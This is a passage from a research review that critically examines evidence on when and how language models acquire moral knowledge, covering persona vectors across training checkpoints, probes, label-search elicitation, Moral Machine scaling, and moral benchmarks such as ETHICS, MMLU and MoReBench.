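Moskvoretskii and colleagues applied this to 17 checkpoints of OLMo-3 7B, from 4.2 billion to 6.1 trillion tokens. Nine fall within the first 84 billion tokens, and the last few come from mid-training. The first usable vectors appear within 0.22 percent of pretraining, which matches the third checkpoint, at about 13 billion tokens. The timing differs by trait. Evil levels off by about 12 billion tokens, while humor barely appears by the end. Moskvoretskii and colleagues suggest that evil comes early because it is common online and simple to portray, while humor requires language skills the base model is still acquiring.

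The "12 billion" and "13 billion" token figures probably refer to the same checkpoint, since 3,000 steps of OLMo-3 come to 12.6 billion tokens. If so, evil was already near its maximum at the first checkpoint where the method worked, so the published curve has no rising part and can't show whether the direction formed gradually or suddenly.

The filter explains the lack of earlier results, because a checkpoint that can't yet write a coherent sentence about Alex produces no texts to average, whatever its activations contain. Moskvoretskii and colleagues call their dates lower bounds, but they mean that the vectors may have formed earlier, which makes the dates upper bounds. Comparing 13 billion tokens with the 2.1 billion at which probes detect moral words in OLMo-2 1B therefore doesn't show that models learn to use moral information later than they encode it. The two figures also come from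 different models, and only the vector method requires fluent writing.

Two controls support the claim that the vectors are specific to each trait. One replaces the persona vector with a random vector of the same length. The other shuffles the labels on the kept texts before averaging, so that the "evil" and "good" groups each contain a mix of both. At five checkpoints, with three random seeds each, both controls barely changed the trait scores or lowered them, while the real vectors had effects three to ten times larger.

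The effect on evil is modest, though. At the end of pretraining, the vector raises the average evil score from 1.5 to 12.7 out of 100 on openings like the one about the wallet. The change varies widely between continuations, with a standard deviation of 26.5, so most of them probably stay harmless while a minority become very dark. The scores are reliable enough to distinguish harmless texts from very dark ones. Human raters agreed with GPT-4.1-mini on 91 percent of pairs in which one text scored below 20 and the other above 70. That agreement is little help in judging whether a difference of a few points between two checkpoints is real.

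The vectors keep changing after they become usable. The earliest ones have a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 to their final versions, and the similarity keeps rising, fastest at first. The early vectors can still steer the finished chat model, although later ones generally steer it better. Moskvoretskii and colleagues conclude that the same direction persists throughout training and that post-training only adjusts how strongly the model expresses it.

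With a similarity of 0.3, the early and final vectors share only about 9 percent of their squared length, so calling them "the same direction" is too strong. Many different directions may instead make text more evil. When Moskvoretskii and colleagues extracted evil vectors separately from descriptions, stories and dialogue, the three vectors had similarities below 0.5 to one another, yet each worked on the other kinds of text. An early vector could therefore work on the chat model without being an early version of the final one.

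The kind of evil also changed. A language model sorted the evil continuations by the psychologist Roy Baumeister's four roots of evil: harm as a means to an end, harm out of wounded pride, harm in the name of an ideal, and sadism. Pride and idealism were rare throughout, and sadism became more common early in training.

### The Apertus replication

The same procedure worked on 15 checkpoints of Apertus-8B. Persona vectors were present at the earliest one, after 210 billion tokens, or 1.4 percent of pretraining. That is about 16 times as much text as OLMo-3 had processed when its first vectors appeared, so the Apertus results show that the vectors exist early in a second model family, but can't show whether they appear as early as in OLMo-3. Apertus has an evil vector even though its team filtered toxic text out of the training data.

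Humor is easier to steer in Apertus than in OLMo-3. Evil vectors from Apertus checkpoints before about 13 trillion tokens have almost no effect on the Apertus chat model, whereas early OLMo-3 vectors do affect the OLMo-3 chat model. Sadism becomes more common during training in both models, but indirect, evasive sycophancy declines only in OLMo-3.

The Apertus curve for evil also combines two steering strengths. Moskvoretskii and colleagues used 0.2 for checkpoints up to 4.2 trillion tokens and 0.5 afterward, because 0.5 made the early checkpoints incoherent. A larger effect late in the curve could therefore be due to the stronger steering alone.

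### Why prompting and steering give different curves

The study's second measure, the pass rate, is a prompted one: the share of continuations that express the trait when a description of Alex calls for it. The pass rate generally rises during pretraining, but the steering effect does not follow it. Vectors from checkpoints with low pass rates can steer as strongly as those from later checkpoints.

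Part of the reason is that only successful continuations go into the vector. Suppose one checkpoint writes a convincing villain in 10 of 100 attempts and a later one does so in 70. The average over the 10 texts could point in a similar direction to the average over the 70, even though the later checkpoint succeeds seven times as often.

The two measures also demand different things of the model. To pass, it has to connect a paragraph about Alex's character with what he would do about a wallet, and keep that up for several sentences. Steering skips the description. How much this matters is clear from the results for evil on the finished base model, where only the form of the prompt varies:

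| Form of the extraction prompt | Generated pairs that pass the filter | Average steering effect |
|---|---|---|
| Description of Alex | 72% | 12.8 |
| Short story | 28% | 12.2 |
| Dialogue | 14% | 9.9 |

Every row uses the same model. Its pass rate varies fivefold while the steering effect hardly changes, so a low pass rate at an early checkpoint could easily be due to the form of the prompt. The same problem makes early models look ignorant when researchers question them.

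But steering may also succeed for shallow reasons. One example from the checkpoint at 21 billion tokens opens with "If Alex had to deal with competitors in business". The unsteered model continues with bland text about producing things nobody else could. With the evil vector, the model writes that Alex has to kill the competitors, and he goes on to kill and maim people across the world. GPT-4.1-mini scores the steered text 89.5 for evil and 61.6 for coherence.

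A vector that only made violent words more probable could produce that text. Neither control excludes this, because a random direction or a shuffled average has no particular connection to violence. A better control would be a vector from text about violent events for which no one is to blame, such as accidents and animal attacks. If it raised evil scores as much as the persona vector does, the persona vector's effect would be weak evidence about character. The evil and impolite vectors also change in parallel during pretraining, which would make sense if both partly represent something more general, like hostility.

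### Playing a villain and judging an act

Portraying an evil character and judging an act wrong are different abilities. A model can continue the wallet story in character by predicting what people described as malicious tend to do in fiction, without representing keeping the cash as wrong. A checkpoint could also reliably separate wrong acts from acceptable ones but be unable to write a convincing villain.

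The trait also covers only part of morality. Moskvoretskii and colleagues define evil as actively seeking to harm or manipulate people out of malice. Breaking a promise out of laziness or hiring a cousin over a better candidate would not count as evil under this definition.

The results are still relevant, because a model that sometimes writes an evil continuation and sometimes a kind one must have something that distinguishes them. Researchers could test with little effort whether that something overlaps with moral knowledge. They could take the persona vector from each checkpoint, measure how far Reblitz-Richardson's context sentences lie along it, and see whether the worse acts lie further in the evil direction. They could also steer with the vector and check whether the model becomes less likely to call theft wrong.

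*Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* reports something closer to that second test. It extracts a direction for each of five moral foundations from short descriptions of violations, then adds it to the activations while the model responds to moral questions. This shifts the model's moral outputs in predictable ways. Steering with sparse features, smaller components of the activations that respond to recognizable kinds of text, has similar effects. These results are good evidence that moral directions can influence what models say about morality. But the paper tested only fully trained models, and adding a direction again doesn't show how much a model relies on it in ordinary use.

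### Which layers affect the output

An appendix to Reblitz-Richardson's study of OLMo-3 7B addresses ordinary use more directly, with a method called causal tracing. Meng and colleagues developed the method in 2022 to locate factual knowledge. Typically, the researcher corrupts the model's input, restores the original activations at a single layer, and measures how much of the original output comes back. A layer with a large effect is one that the output depends on. Reblitz-Richardson applied a version of this to the moral-word pairs at three checkpoints and compared the most influential layer with the layer where a probe reads moral content best:

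| Step | Most influential layer | Most readable layer | Average effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 0 | 0.01 |
| 705,000 | 5 | 19 | 7.84 |
| 1,413,814 | 0 | 10 | 7.95 |

After training, moral content is easiest to read from the activations around the middle of the model's 32 layers, but changing the activations near the start affects the output most. Reblitz-Richardson tentatively interprets this to mean that the model stores moral information in different layers from those where it uses it.

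Reblitz-Richardson presents the finding as exploratory and gives several reasons not to rely on it. By mid-training, many layers reach nearly 100 percent probe accuracy, so the highest-scoring layer varies with the random seed. The probe result in the middle row comes from a neighboring checkpoint, at step 668,000. Most importantly, the experiment has no comparison with non-moral sentences, so the early layers might matter just as much for sentences about the weather.

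That last problem probably accounts for much of the pattern. If a researcher corrupts the input and then restores the first layer, every later layer receives activations close to the originals, and most of the output should return whatever the sentence is about. This method should therefore generally find influence near the start. The average effect is tiny at step 0 because the output of a random network hardly reflects the meaning of its input, so the growth from 0.01 to 7.84 may show only that the model learned to use language. The results also can't show when moral information began to affect the output, because there is no checkpoint between step 0 and step 705,000, which is halfway through the main stage. The obvious next step would be to repeat the tracing on the sentiment and grammar pairs.

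### Moral labels without human supervision

Steering and tracing both alter a model's activations. Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei (2026), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models*, don't alter them, but change how they read out a base model's answers. They take thousands of questions together and search for a set of answers that the model itself scores as consistent, rather than asking about one act at a time.

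The algorithm, Internal Coherence Maximization, comes from Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*. Each item is a claim followed by "I think this Claim is", and the label is True or False. The algorithm gives every possible set of labels a score:

score = α × Σ log P(label i | claim i, all other claims and their labels) − number of contradictions

The sum is high if the model, shown all the other labeled claims as examples, finds each remaining label easy to predict. The last term penalizes pairs of labels that can't both be right, and α, usually 50, sets the balance between the two. Trying every set of labels is impossible, so the algorithm searches:

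1. Label a few claims at random. Wen and colleagues found that eight works well.
2. Pick another claim and give it the label that the model considers more probable, given the claims labeled so far.
3. If this creates a contradiction, compare the permitted combinations of labels and keep the one with the highest score.
4. Keep the change if the total score rises. If it falls, keep the change only occasionally, and less often as the search goes on.
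5. Repeat, sometimes returning to earlier claims to correct them.

Wen and colleagues illustrate the score with four claims: that lying is more harmless than honesty, that honesty is more harmless than lying, and the same two claims about cheating on software tests and writing correct code. There are four ways to label these claims without contradiction. Two of them treat honesty and cheating on tests as the more harmless options, or lying and writing correct code, so one label is a poor guide to the other. The remaining two are both coherent, but one of them gets every answer backwards. The model's existing association between "harmless" and honesty favors the correct one, and the search adds no moral information of its own.

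Alizadeh and colleagues ran the label search on four finished base models: Llama-3.1 8B and 70B, Mistral 7B and OLMo-2 13B. One test used a sample of 2,024 items from the Commonsense Norm Bank, a collection of 1.7 million everyday moral judgments from crowd workers. With a plain prompt, Llama-3.1 8B did only marginally better than chance and the 70B model reached about 75 percent. With the label search, all four models reached at least 81 percent. The chat versions of the same models scored lower than this, both with plain prompts and with many worked examples.

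The other main test was ETHICS, a benchmark with separate tasks for different moral theories. Accuracies in percent include:

| Task | Model | Plain prompt | Label search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commonsense | Llama-3.1 8B | 65 | 86 |
| Commonsense | Mistral 7B | 67 | 96 |
| Duties and justice | Llama-3.1 8B | about 58 | 80 |
| Duties and justice | Llama-3.1 70B | below 80 | 94 |
| Utilitarianism | Llama-3.1 8B | 52 | 60 |
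| Utilitarianism | Llama-3.1 70B | 76 | 82 |
| Utilitarianism | Mistral 7B | 49 | 60 |

Each task has about 1,000 items, so gaps of 20 points are far too large to be sampling error. On ETHICS, models trained on human labels did better than the raw search, but training the base models on their own search labels closed that gap on most tasks. The two benchmarks aren't independent evidence, because the Norm Bank includes the commonsense items from ETHICS, along with material from Social Chemistry, Moral Stories and Social Bias Frames.

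### What the gap says about latent knowledge

Both columns of that table use the same weights, and no human supplied labels. The simplest conclusion is that the base models already had the information and plain prompts failed to bring it out. Alizadeh and colleagues make the stronger claim of latent moral reasoning, but accurate labels on short scenarios aren't enough to show that the models reason.

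Some of the gap is surely due to format, because the model is given many worked examples of how to answer during the search and none in a plain prompt. Alizadeh and colleagues gave worked examples to the chat models but report no such comparison for the base models, so it isn't clear how much the search for coherent labels adds. A useful baseline would be to give base models examples with random labels, which convey the format without the answers. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) uses this baseline for other tasks.

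A coherent set of labels may also track the wrong concept. Wen and colleagues secretly defined the "better" of two poems as whichever one mentioned the sun, and the search did no better than guessing, because nothing connects the sun with the quality of a poem. Canavan and colleagues tested a related algorithm that needs less computation, and several other methods, on political statements labeled for both truth and political leaning. Most methods recovered the political leaning even when the prompt asked about truth. For moral claims, the labels could most obviously track pleasantness instead, since most wrong acts are also unpleasant.

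The utilitarian task is to identify which of two events is more pleasant, so a search that had picked up pleasantness should do well on it. Scores are instead lowest on this task, which counts against that rival explanation. The evidence isn't conclusive, because the differences can be subtle. One pair compares a game of hide-and-seek that makes a little brother giggle with one that tires him out enough for a nap.

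Contamination is harder to dismiss, because ETHICS has been public since 2020 and some of its longer scenarios come from a Reddit forum where users vote on who was in the wrong. If a model's training text contained the items with their labels, the search could be recovering memorized answers. Wen and colleagues acknowledge this concern for their own benchmarks but can't check it for Llama, whose training data aren't public. OLMo-2's training data are public, so someone could check that model for contamination.

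The third test in Alizadeh and colleagues is the weakest evidence of latent knowledge. It combines 38 statements based on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights with 213 groups of people, giving 8,094 claims such as "women have the right to equal pay". Base models failed on 12.0 percent of the claims, chat models on 9.9 percent and the label search on 4.1 percent. But the correct label for a given right is the same for every group, and the label search favors labels that are easy to predict from one another, so it would tend to change outlying answers to match the rest even if the model had no information about the group. Some "failures" may also be factual judgments, since people in some countries can't in practice leave and return freely. Error rates were much lower when the claims used "should have the right".

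### The missing curve for prompted verdicts

The most direct evidence of how models use moral knowledge would come from prompting every checkpoint with a moral test. The natural choices are ETHICS, Social Chemistry, which collects everyday rules of conduct, and Moral Stories, which pairs norms with acts that follow or break them. No one seems to have published such scores across the checkpoints of Pythia, OLMo or Amber, although a developer may well have run one of these tests internally. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* notes that most research on moral reasoning in language models examines their outputs. The studies that follow moral knowledge through pretraining have instead used probes. The nearest substitute is the pass rate for evil, which measures how a model acts rather than how it judges.

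A plain prompted curve might not be very useful anyway. If Llama-3.1 8B is barely above chance on the Norm Bank after all of its pretraining, earlier checkpoints would presumably also score near 50 percent, and the flat curve wouldn't show when the model acquired the information that the label search later finds in it.

Running the label search itself at each checkpoint is an attractive alternative. OLMo-2 13B, one of the four models in the study, has public checkpoints. The search takes so much computation that Alizadeh and colleagues cut their samples to about 2,000 items. But Canavan and colleagues describe a method that needs much less computation and gives labels of similar accuracy. It repeatedly feeds a model's own answers back to it as examples.

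A search that depends on labeled examples in the prompt could fail at early checkpoints simply because they copy the labels indiscriminately, as *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* found for OLMo-2 1B. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) argues on theoretical grounds that methods of this kind succeed when the pretrained model already closely approximates the process that generated the data. A late rise in the search's accuracy could therefore come from better moral knowledge, better use of examples or a better model of text in general. Easy factual claims would also be a useful control here. If the factual labels became accurate at 50 billion tokens and the moral ones only at 500 billion, the method would be unlikely to explain the delay.

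## Comparisons across model sizes

Saved checkpoints show how one model changes during training. Comparing finished models of different sizes can show whether models with more weights end up with more moral knowledge, though almost all of these comparisons also vary something besides size. On prompted tests, larger models usually do better, but the gains are slow and uneven. In the activations of base models, size makes surprisingly little difference, and in one family the smallest model shows the clearest moral distinctions.

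### What a clean comparison needs

In a clean comparison, the models differ only in their number of weights. They train on the same text, in the same order, for the same number of tokens, and researchers test them before any post-training. EleutherAI designed the Pythia models this way.

Every Pythia model trained on about 300 billion tokens, which is roughly 4,300 tokens per parameter for the smallest model and 25 for the largest. The largest model could have learned much more from further text, so a small gap between sizes might widen with longer training.

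A probe can also fit almost any labels more easily on a wider model, because it has more weights. The 12B model has 5,120 activations per token and the 70M model has 512, so a probe on the 12B model has ten times as many weights. To account for this, researchers would need to run a random-label control at each size or reduce every model's activations to the same number.

No one seems to have published moral probe or prompt results across the Pythia sizes. The closest is Hugging Face's *Ethics Probes*, a set of downloadable probes for the 6.9B model alone, and its main page gives no scores. The gap is strange because running Reblitz-Richardson's sentence pairs through eight finished models would take little computation. Prompts would probably reveal less than probes, since Pythia models of every size failed Hu and Frank's grammar question when they had to answer "1" or "2".

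### A scaling law for driverless-car dilemmas

*Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (Takemoto, 2026) covers the widest range of sizes, with 75 chat model configurations from 0.27 billion to 1 trillion parameters. The questions follow the Moral Machine, an online experiment that collected 40 million decisions about whom a driverless car should spare when it can't avoid a crash.

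Takemoto generated 10,000 such dilemmas by varying nine factors: the characters' age, gender, social status, fitness, species and number, whether they are crossing legally, whether they are passengers or pedestrians, and whether the car must swerve to spare them. For each factor, the analysis estimates how much changing it, such as from pet to human, raises the chance that the model spares a character, averaged over the other factors. A model that spares the humans in 80 percent of such choices and the pets in 20 percent has a value of 0.6 for species.

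Each model therefore gets nine numbers, m₁ to m₉. The original participants' decisions give nine more, h₁ to h₉, and the distance between the two lists is

D = √[(m₁ − h₁)² + (m₂ − h₂)² + … + (m₉ − h₉)²]

D falls as the number of parameters, S, rises, approximately in proportion to S^−0.10. The arithmetic is simple:

| Increase in parameters | D is multiplied by | Reduction in D |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 0.93 | 7% |
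| 10 times | 0.79 | 21% |
| 100 times | 0.63 | 37% |
| 1,000 times | 0.50 | 50% |

Halving D requires a 2^(1/0.10) = 1,024-fold increase in model size. The exponent has a standard error of 0.01, and raising or lowering it by that amount changes the required increase to about 550-fold or 2,200-fold, respectively. The study covers a 3,700-fold range of model sizes, over which the formula predicts a 56 percent reduction in D.

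Size accounts for half the variation in D on a logarithmic scale (R² = 0.50), so individual models often depart from the trend. Judging by the scatter in Takemoto's simplest regression, a model with ten times as many parameters as another would be closer to people only about three-quarters of the time. A curve in which D falls by a fixed amount with each tenfold increase in size fits almost as well (R² = 0.47) as a power law, in which D falls by a fixed percentage, so the data don't establish that the relationship is a power law.

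### What the distance leaves out

A model that chose at random would have zero for all nine values, so its D would equal the length of the human list, treated as a vector. *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models* (bin Ahmad and Takemoto, 2024) gives rounded human values, from which this length is 1.1 to 1.2. Takemoto's simplest regression gives a typical D of about 1.4 at 1 billion parameters, 1.1 at 10 billion and 0.7 at 1 trillion. By this rough calculation, a typical model with fewer than about 5 to 10 billion parameters is further from human preferences than random choice would be.

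Models can do worse than chance because their choices can differ consistently from people's. In the 2024 study, for example, Llama 3.1 8B tended to spare the smaller group, and several small Llama models favored men over women.

A model can also move away from the human average by agreeing with people too consistently. Versions of GPT-4 had values above 0.9 for sparing humans over pets and larger groups over smaller ones, where the human values are about 0.6. A model with perfect information about what most people prefer will still overshoot the average if it always chooses that option. D therefore measures how well a model reproduces the proportions in human answers rather than its knowledge of moral norms.

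The average may not be a good target, either. The participants, most of them from Western countries, tended to spare people of higher social status and people who looked fit. A model that gave no weight to status would have a larger D for that attribute, though many people would think its answers better.

The models also differ in more than size. Takemoto mostly chose instruction-tuned versions because base models often gave unreliable answers, so the trend also reflects the effects of post-training and of following the question format. The sizes of proprietary models are estimates from published literature. The 75 configurations include successive versions of DeepSeek V3 and some models with thinking mode both on and off, so they are not 75 independent models.

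Takemoto partly addresses this with a regression that allows each model family its own trend and adjusts for release date and reasoning. The exponent then becomes 0.12, and D falls with size in all four named families. Release date makes no detectable difference, but 95 percent of the models came out in 2024 or 2025, so a trend had little time to appear.

In the regression, models with 1 billion parameters that reason at length before answering are about 30 percent closer to people than those that answer quickly. At 100 billion parameters, they are only about 9 percent closer. Some of the reasoning models are the quick-answering models with thinking switched on, so when a small model answers quickly, part of its distance from people probably arises because it doesn't use all the information it has.

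The 2024 study of 52 models had already found the same direction of effect among open models. Proprietary models and open models with more than 10 billion parameters were relatively close to human preferences. Updates to a model didn't consistently bring it closer. Within a family, larger models weren't always closer either. Claude 3 Opus, the largest of its generation, went against human preferences on three factors, while the preferences of Claude 3 Haiku, the smallest, were mostly in the same direction as people's but too strong.

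### Size and the activations of base models

Probing base models removes post-training from the comparison and doesn't require the models to answer questions. OLMo-2 1B and 7B come closest to a clean comparison here. Both were trained on about 4 trillion tokens of similar text with the same tokenizer, but they were released several months apart, and Ai2 averaged several runs to make the final 7B.

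*How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* finds almost the same arrangement of the six moral foundations in the 1B and 7B models. The average cosine similarity between the foundations' directions ranges from 0.22 to 0.27 across the layers of the 1B model and from 0.19 to 0.24 in the 7B. The overlap between directions for dilemmas and those for the two foundations in conflict is also similar in both models, and almost three times as large as the overlap with unrelated foundations. Probes trained on short declarative sentences classify longer, narrative dilemmas poorly at both sizes, mainly because their decision thresholds don't carry over.

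The one apparent effect of model size is on critical noise, which averages 5.0 in the 1B model and 10.6 in the 7B. But the test stopped at a noise level of 10 for the 1B model and 100 for the 7B, so the 7B's average is higher than any score the 1B could have received. The comparison also doesn't correct for the size of the activations, which explained most of the earlier differences in critical noise.

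The models may differ in moral knowledge even though their geometry is similar. The 1B model already classifies nearly all the moral and neutral test sentences correctly, so a larger model could hardly do better on that test. The pairs that differ only in context would be more informative, since probes on the 1B model still make mistakes on them. Reblitz-Richardson doesn't appear to have tested the 7B model on these pairs.

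*Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* covers more sizes, with seven base models from 7 to 70 billion parameters. It tests whether Reddit posts score higher along a moral foundation's direction when people have labeled them with that foundation. The separation between the labeled posts and the others is the average distance one group's scores would have to move to match the other's, measured in within-group standard deviations.

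Separation is strongest in Qwen2.5-7B, one of the smallest models, which averages 0.59 over the five foundations. Individual results in the study range from 0.16 to 0.71. Even in Qwen2.5-7B, a randomly chosen post with the right label outscores one without it only about 66 percent of the time. Separation is weaker in the 14B and 32B versions of Qwen2.5, where posts with the label often score lower than the others in the middle layers. In Llama-3.1, separation hardly changes from 8B to 70B, but the directions become slightly more consistent. They point the wrong way in 33 percent of layers in the 8B base model and 25 percent in the 70B.

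The choice of layer doesn't explain Qwen2.5's decline. The study reports the best layer for each foundation, which should if anything favor larger models, because they have more layers to choose from.

A better explanation may be that the study reads each foundation from a single direction. *Uncovering Latent Human Wellbeing in LLM Embeddings* (Freire, Tan and Emmons, 2023) had a similar problem. It used the utilitarianism task from ETHICS, which pairs events such as using a toothbrush with soft bristles and using one that hurts the gums. Without using the labels, it reduced each model's activations to the few directions along which they varied most, and then fitted a simple classifier.

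When the classifier used ten directions, accuracy in one family, Microsoft's DeBERTa, rose with model size and then fell. Freire and colleagues suspected overfitting in the largest model. The later paper on the same work, *Uncovering Latent Human Wellbeing in Language Model Embeddings* (2024), reports that accuracy doesn't fall with size in any of the four families if the classifier uses enough directions. A larger model may spread the relevant information over more directions, so a classifier limited to a few of them misses more of it.

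The same could be true of the larger Qwen2.5 models. Fitting ordinary linear probes to all their activations would test this. If the probes did as well at 32B as at 7B, the decline would come from the measurement rather than from the models' moral knowledge. Without that comparison, the result is good evidence that size doesn't automatically make moral foundations easier to detect, but weak evidence that larger models encode them less well.

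### ETHICS scores since 2020

ETHICS has the longest record of scores on moral questions, though the methods have changed so much that the scores don't form a single curve. Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020), in *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values*, introduced it with more than 130,000 examples and tested five language models. They trained four of them on labeled examples and gave GPT-3 only a few examples in its prompt. The hard test set contains examples selected to remove superficial cues. Average scores over the five tasks, in percent, were:

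| Model | Parameters, approximately | Standard test | Hard test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | – | 24.2 | 24.2 |
| BERT-base | 110 million | 51.6 | 24.0 |
| BERT-large | 340 million | 56.1 | 27.7 |
| RoBERTa-large | 355 million | 68.0 | 44.1 |
| ALBERT-xxlarge | 235 million | 71.0 | 47.9 |
| GPT-3, few examples | 175 billion | 39.3 | 32.3 |

The two BERT models make the cleanest comparison of size. BERT-large is about three times as big as BERT-base but scored only about four points higher on each test. RoBERTa-large is about as big as BERT-large but was trained on roughly ten times as much text, and it scored 12 points higher on the standard test and 16 higher on the hard one. ALBERT-xxlarge scored highest. It has fewer parameters than BERT-large or RoBERTa-large, partly because its layers share them. In this small group, the amount of training text and the design of the model mattered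 more than the number of parameters.

GPT-3's low scores aren't evidence against a benefit from size, because the other models were trained on thousands of labeled examples and GPT-3 wasn't. The other models' scores measure how well they learned to give the benchmark's labels, which depends partly on knowledge they gained from those examples rather than from pretraining.

The scoring makes later progress look more dramatic. Justice questions come in groups of four. One group lists four possible reasons for nagging one's son, including that he failed a math exam and that he cooked chicken instead of beef. A model gets credit only if it judges all four correctly, so random guessing scores 0.5⁴, or about 6 percent.

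*An Evaluation of GPT-4 on the ETHICS Dataset* (Rodionov, Goertzel and Goertzel, 2023) found that GPT-4 got 86 percent of the hard justice groups right, compared with 38 percent for ALBERT-xxlarge. On single statements, GPT-4's accuracy was 96 percent. A group counts as right only if all four of its statements are right, so if ALBERT's errors were independent, its 38 percent would correspond to about 79 percent on single statements (0.79⁴ is 0.39). The 48-point gap between the models on groups would then be about 17 points on single statements.

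Prompting accounts for part of that gap. GPT-4 reached 86 percent when Rodionov and colleagues added 50 similar training examples to each prompt, but about 70 percent with three. Wording mattered just as much on the commonsense task. Accuracy on long stories from Reddit rose from 60 to 78 percent when the prompt asked whether the narrator did the right or wrong thing instead of using the forum's own insult. On short stories, accuracy was 78 percent with the same question and 95 percent when the prompt asked whether the action was acceptable.

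These tests used only 50 to 100 items per task. They also provide little evidence about the effect of size, because OpenAI hasn't published the number of parameters in GPT-4 and had already post-trained it. Other results are hard to add to the series. For example, *Prompt and Prejudice* (2024) tested Llama 3, Qwen and Mistral but scored each statement separately.

The best recent comparison of base models by size is between Llama-3.1 8B and 70B, in tests by Alizadeh and colleagues. On utilitarianism, their label search raised both models' scores but barely narrowed the gap of more than 20 points between them. This suggests that the larger model has more of the relevant information, or at least that the information is easier to extract from it. Size isn't the only factor, though, since Mistral 7B clearly beat the similar-sized Llama-3.1 8B on the commonsense task.

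Hancox-Li and Blili-Hamelin (2024), in *Is ETHICS about ethics?*, question the validity of the ETHICS benchmark, partly because knowing general moral theory is different from acting morally. This is an important objection to using ETHICS to test whether a model behaves well, but it matters less for measuring knowledge of moral norms.

### The "moral scenarios" questions in MMLU

MMLU is a large collection of multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects, and developers have reported scores on it for models of many sizes. Scores on its "moral scenarios" task are a poor record of how moral knowledge varies with model size because of the task's format.

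In an example question from *Let's Do a Thought Experiment* (2023), the narrator drives very fast on a racetrack in one scenario and in the suburbs in the other. The model must choose whether both acts are wrong, only the first is, only the second is, or neither is. *Skin-in-the-Game* (2024) notes that the two situations in a question are unrelated, so pairing them makes the question harder without adding moral content.

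Suppose a model judges single scenarios correctly with probability p, and its errors are independent. It then gets both right with probability p²:

| Accuracy on one scenario | Accuracy on the pair |
|---|---|
| 50% | 25% |
| 60% | 36% |
| 70% | 49% |
| 90% | 81% |

Pairing alone therefore can't explain why a model that judges single scenarios correctly 70 percent of the time would score near 25 percent. The model also has to keep the verdicts in order and match them to the correct letter. A model that couldn't match verdicts to letters would score about 25 percent however much it had learned about dangerous driving. Small models often score close to that level, and many of them do poorly on questions with lettered answers, whatever the subject.

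A sudden rise in accuracy at some size could therefore come from the format alone. Asking about each scenario separately and comparing the result with the paired score would test this.

Large models had trouble with the task too. *Let's Do a Thought Experiment* tested the 540-billion-parameter Flan-PaLM on it because it was among the tasks where models did worst. *Skin-in-the-Game* reports that having models consider the people a decision affects significantly raised their scores compared with plain and step-by-step prompts. The weights didn't change, so the lower scores understated what the models could do. The extra reasoning may have helped the models judge each case or only helped them keep the two cases apart.

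### When the largest model doesn't reason best

The tests discussed so far all score a choice or a label. *MoReBench* (Chiu, Lee and colleagues, 2025) instead grades the reasoning that models write before they answer. On this test, the largest model in a family often did worse than a smaller one.

The benchmark has 1,000 moral dilemmas, each with at least 20 criteria written by people with training in moral philosophy. A criterion might require the model to mention a particular person's interests, or to explain how two considerations weigh against each other. Each criterion has a weight from −3 to +3. Another language model, GPT-oss-120b, grades whether the reasoning meets each one. Chiu and colleagues ran their tests on half the dilemmas and kept the rest private.

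On the regular score, the largest model didn't come first in any of five families. The medium-sized model led in GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5, and the smallest led in Claude 4, GPT-oss and Qwen3. Results on two groups of criteria give an idea of the differences:

| Models, from largest to smallest | Relevant considerations identified (%) | Logical criteria satisfied (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, mini, nano | 55.9, 58.9, 55.0 | 51.5, 53.0, 50.6 |
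| Claude Opus 4.1, Sonnet 4 | 52.8, 58.1 | 43.3, 51.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, Flash, Flash-Lite | 32.1, 36.9, 33.3 | 26.9, 33.2, 28.4 |
| GPT-oss 120B, 20B | 48.8, 55.9 | 47.0, 54.5 |
| Qwen3 235B, 30B | 69.1, 69.0 | 65.1, 64.7 |

Some of these gaps are tiny, and Qwen3's two models are practically tied. The clearest reversals are in Claude and GPT-oss, where the smaller model satisfies 7 or 8 percentage points more of the logical criteria.

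Chiu and colleagues suggest that larger models work out more of the problem internally, whereas smaller ones have to write out more steps. Longer reasoning gives the grader more opportunities to find something that meets a criterion. They therefore also calculate a length-corrected score:

corrected score = regular score × 1,000 / average length in characters

With this correction, the largest model comes first in four of the five families, all except Gemini. But the correction heavily favors short reasoning. For example, a hypothetical model that scores 40 with 2,000 characters of reasoning gets a corrected score of 20, while one that scores 30 with 1,000 characters gets 30. The larger models may lead the corrected ranking mostly because they write less. Comparing models at several fixed lengths would be fairer than using either the raw or the corrected score.

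For the closed models, the graded text is often only a summary of the reasoning, and the developers don't publish the models' sizes. GPT-oss and Qwen3 avoid both problems, but they are post-trained reasoning models, and developers may train the small and large versions differently. The results are therefore poor evidence about how pretraining at different sizes affects moral knowledge.

They also don't contradict Takemoto's trend. With that much scatter, a larger model would often score lower than a smaller one even on Takemoto's measure. *MoReBench* also tests something more demanding than knowing which acts people condemn. A large model could recognize that a teacher shouldn't share a student's medical records, say so in one line, and lose points for leaving out other considerations.

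## Moral knowledge and general language competence

If moral knowledge grows only as general language competence grows, a model's scores on general benchmarks should nearly determine its score on a moral one. Among finished chat models, scores on the ETHICS benchmark follow general ability about as closely as scores on another general benchmark would. The link looks weaker in base models, possibly because they handle the test format badly. Neither result shows whether moral knowledge and general competence develop together during pretraining.

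### Building a capabilities score

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, wanted to know which AI safety benchmarks mostly measure general ability. The title is their word for presenting gains in capability as gains in safety. They ran 26 chat models and 27 base models on 12 general benchmarks, including exam questions, school math and everyday physical reasoning. For each group of models, they then built a score as follows:

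1. Put the results in a table B, with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark.
2. Rescale every column to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, so that no benchmark counts for more just because its scores are more spread out.
3. Find the weighted combination of benchmarks along which the models differ most. This is the first principal component, a list of 12 weights, v.
4. Multiply each model's rescaled results by these weights and add them up:

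capabilities score of model i = B(i,1)·v₁ + B(i,2)·v₂ + … + B(i,12)·v₁₂

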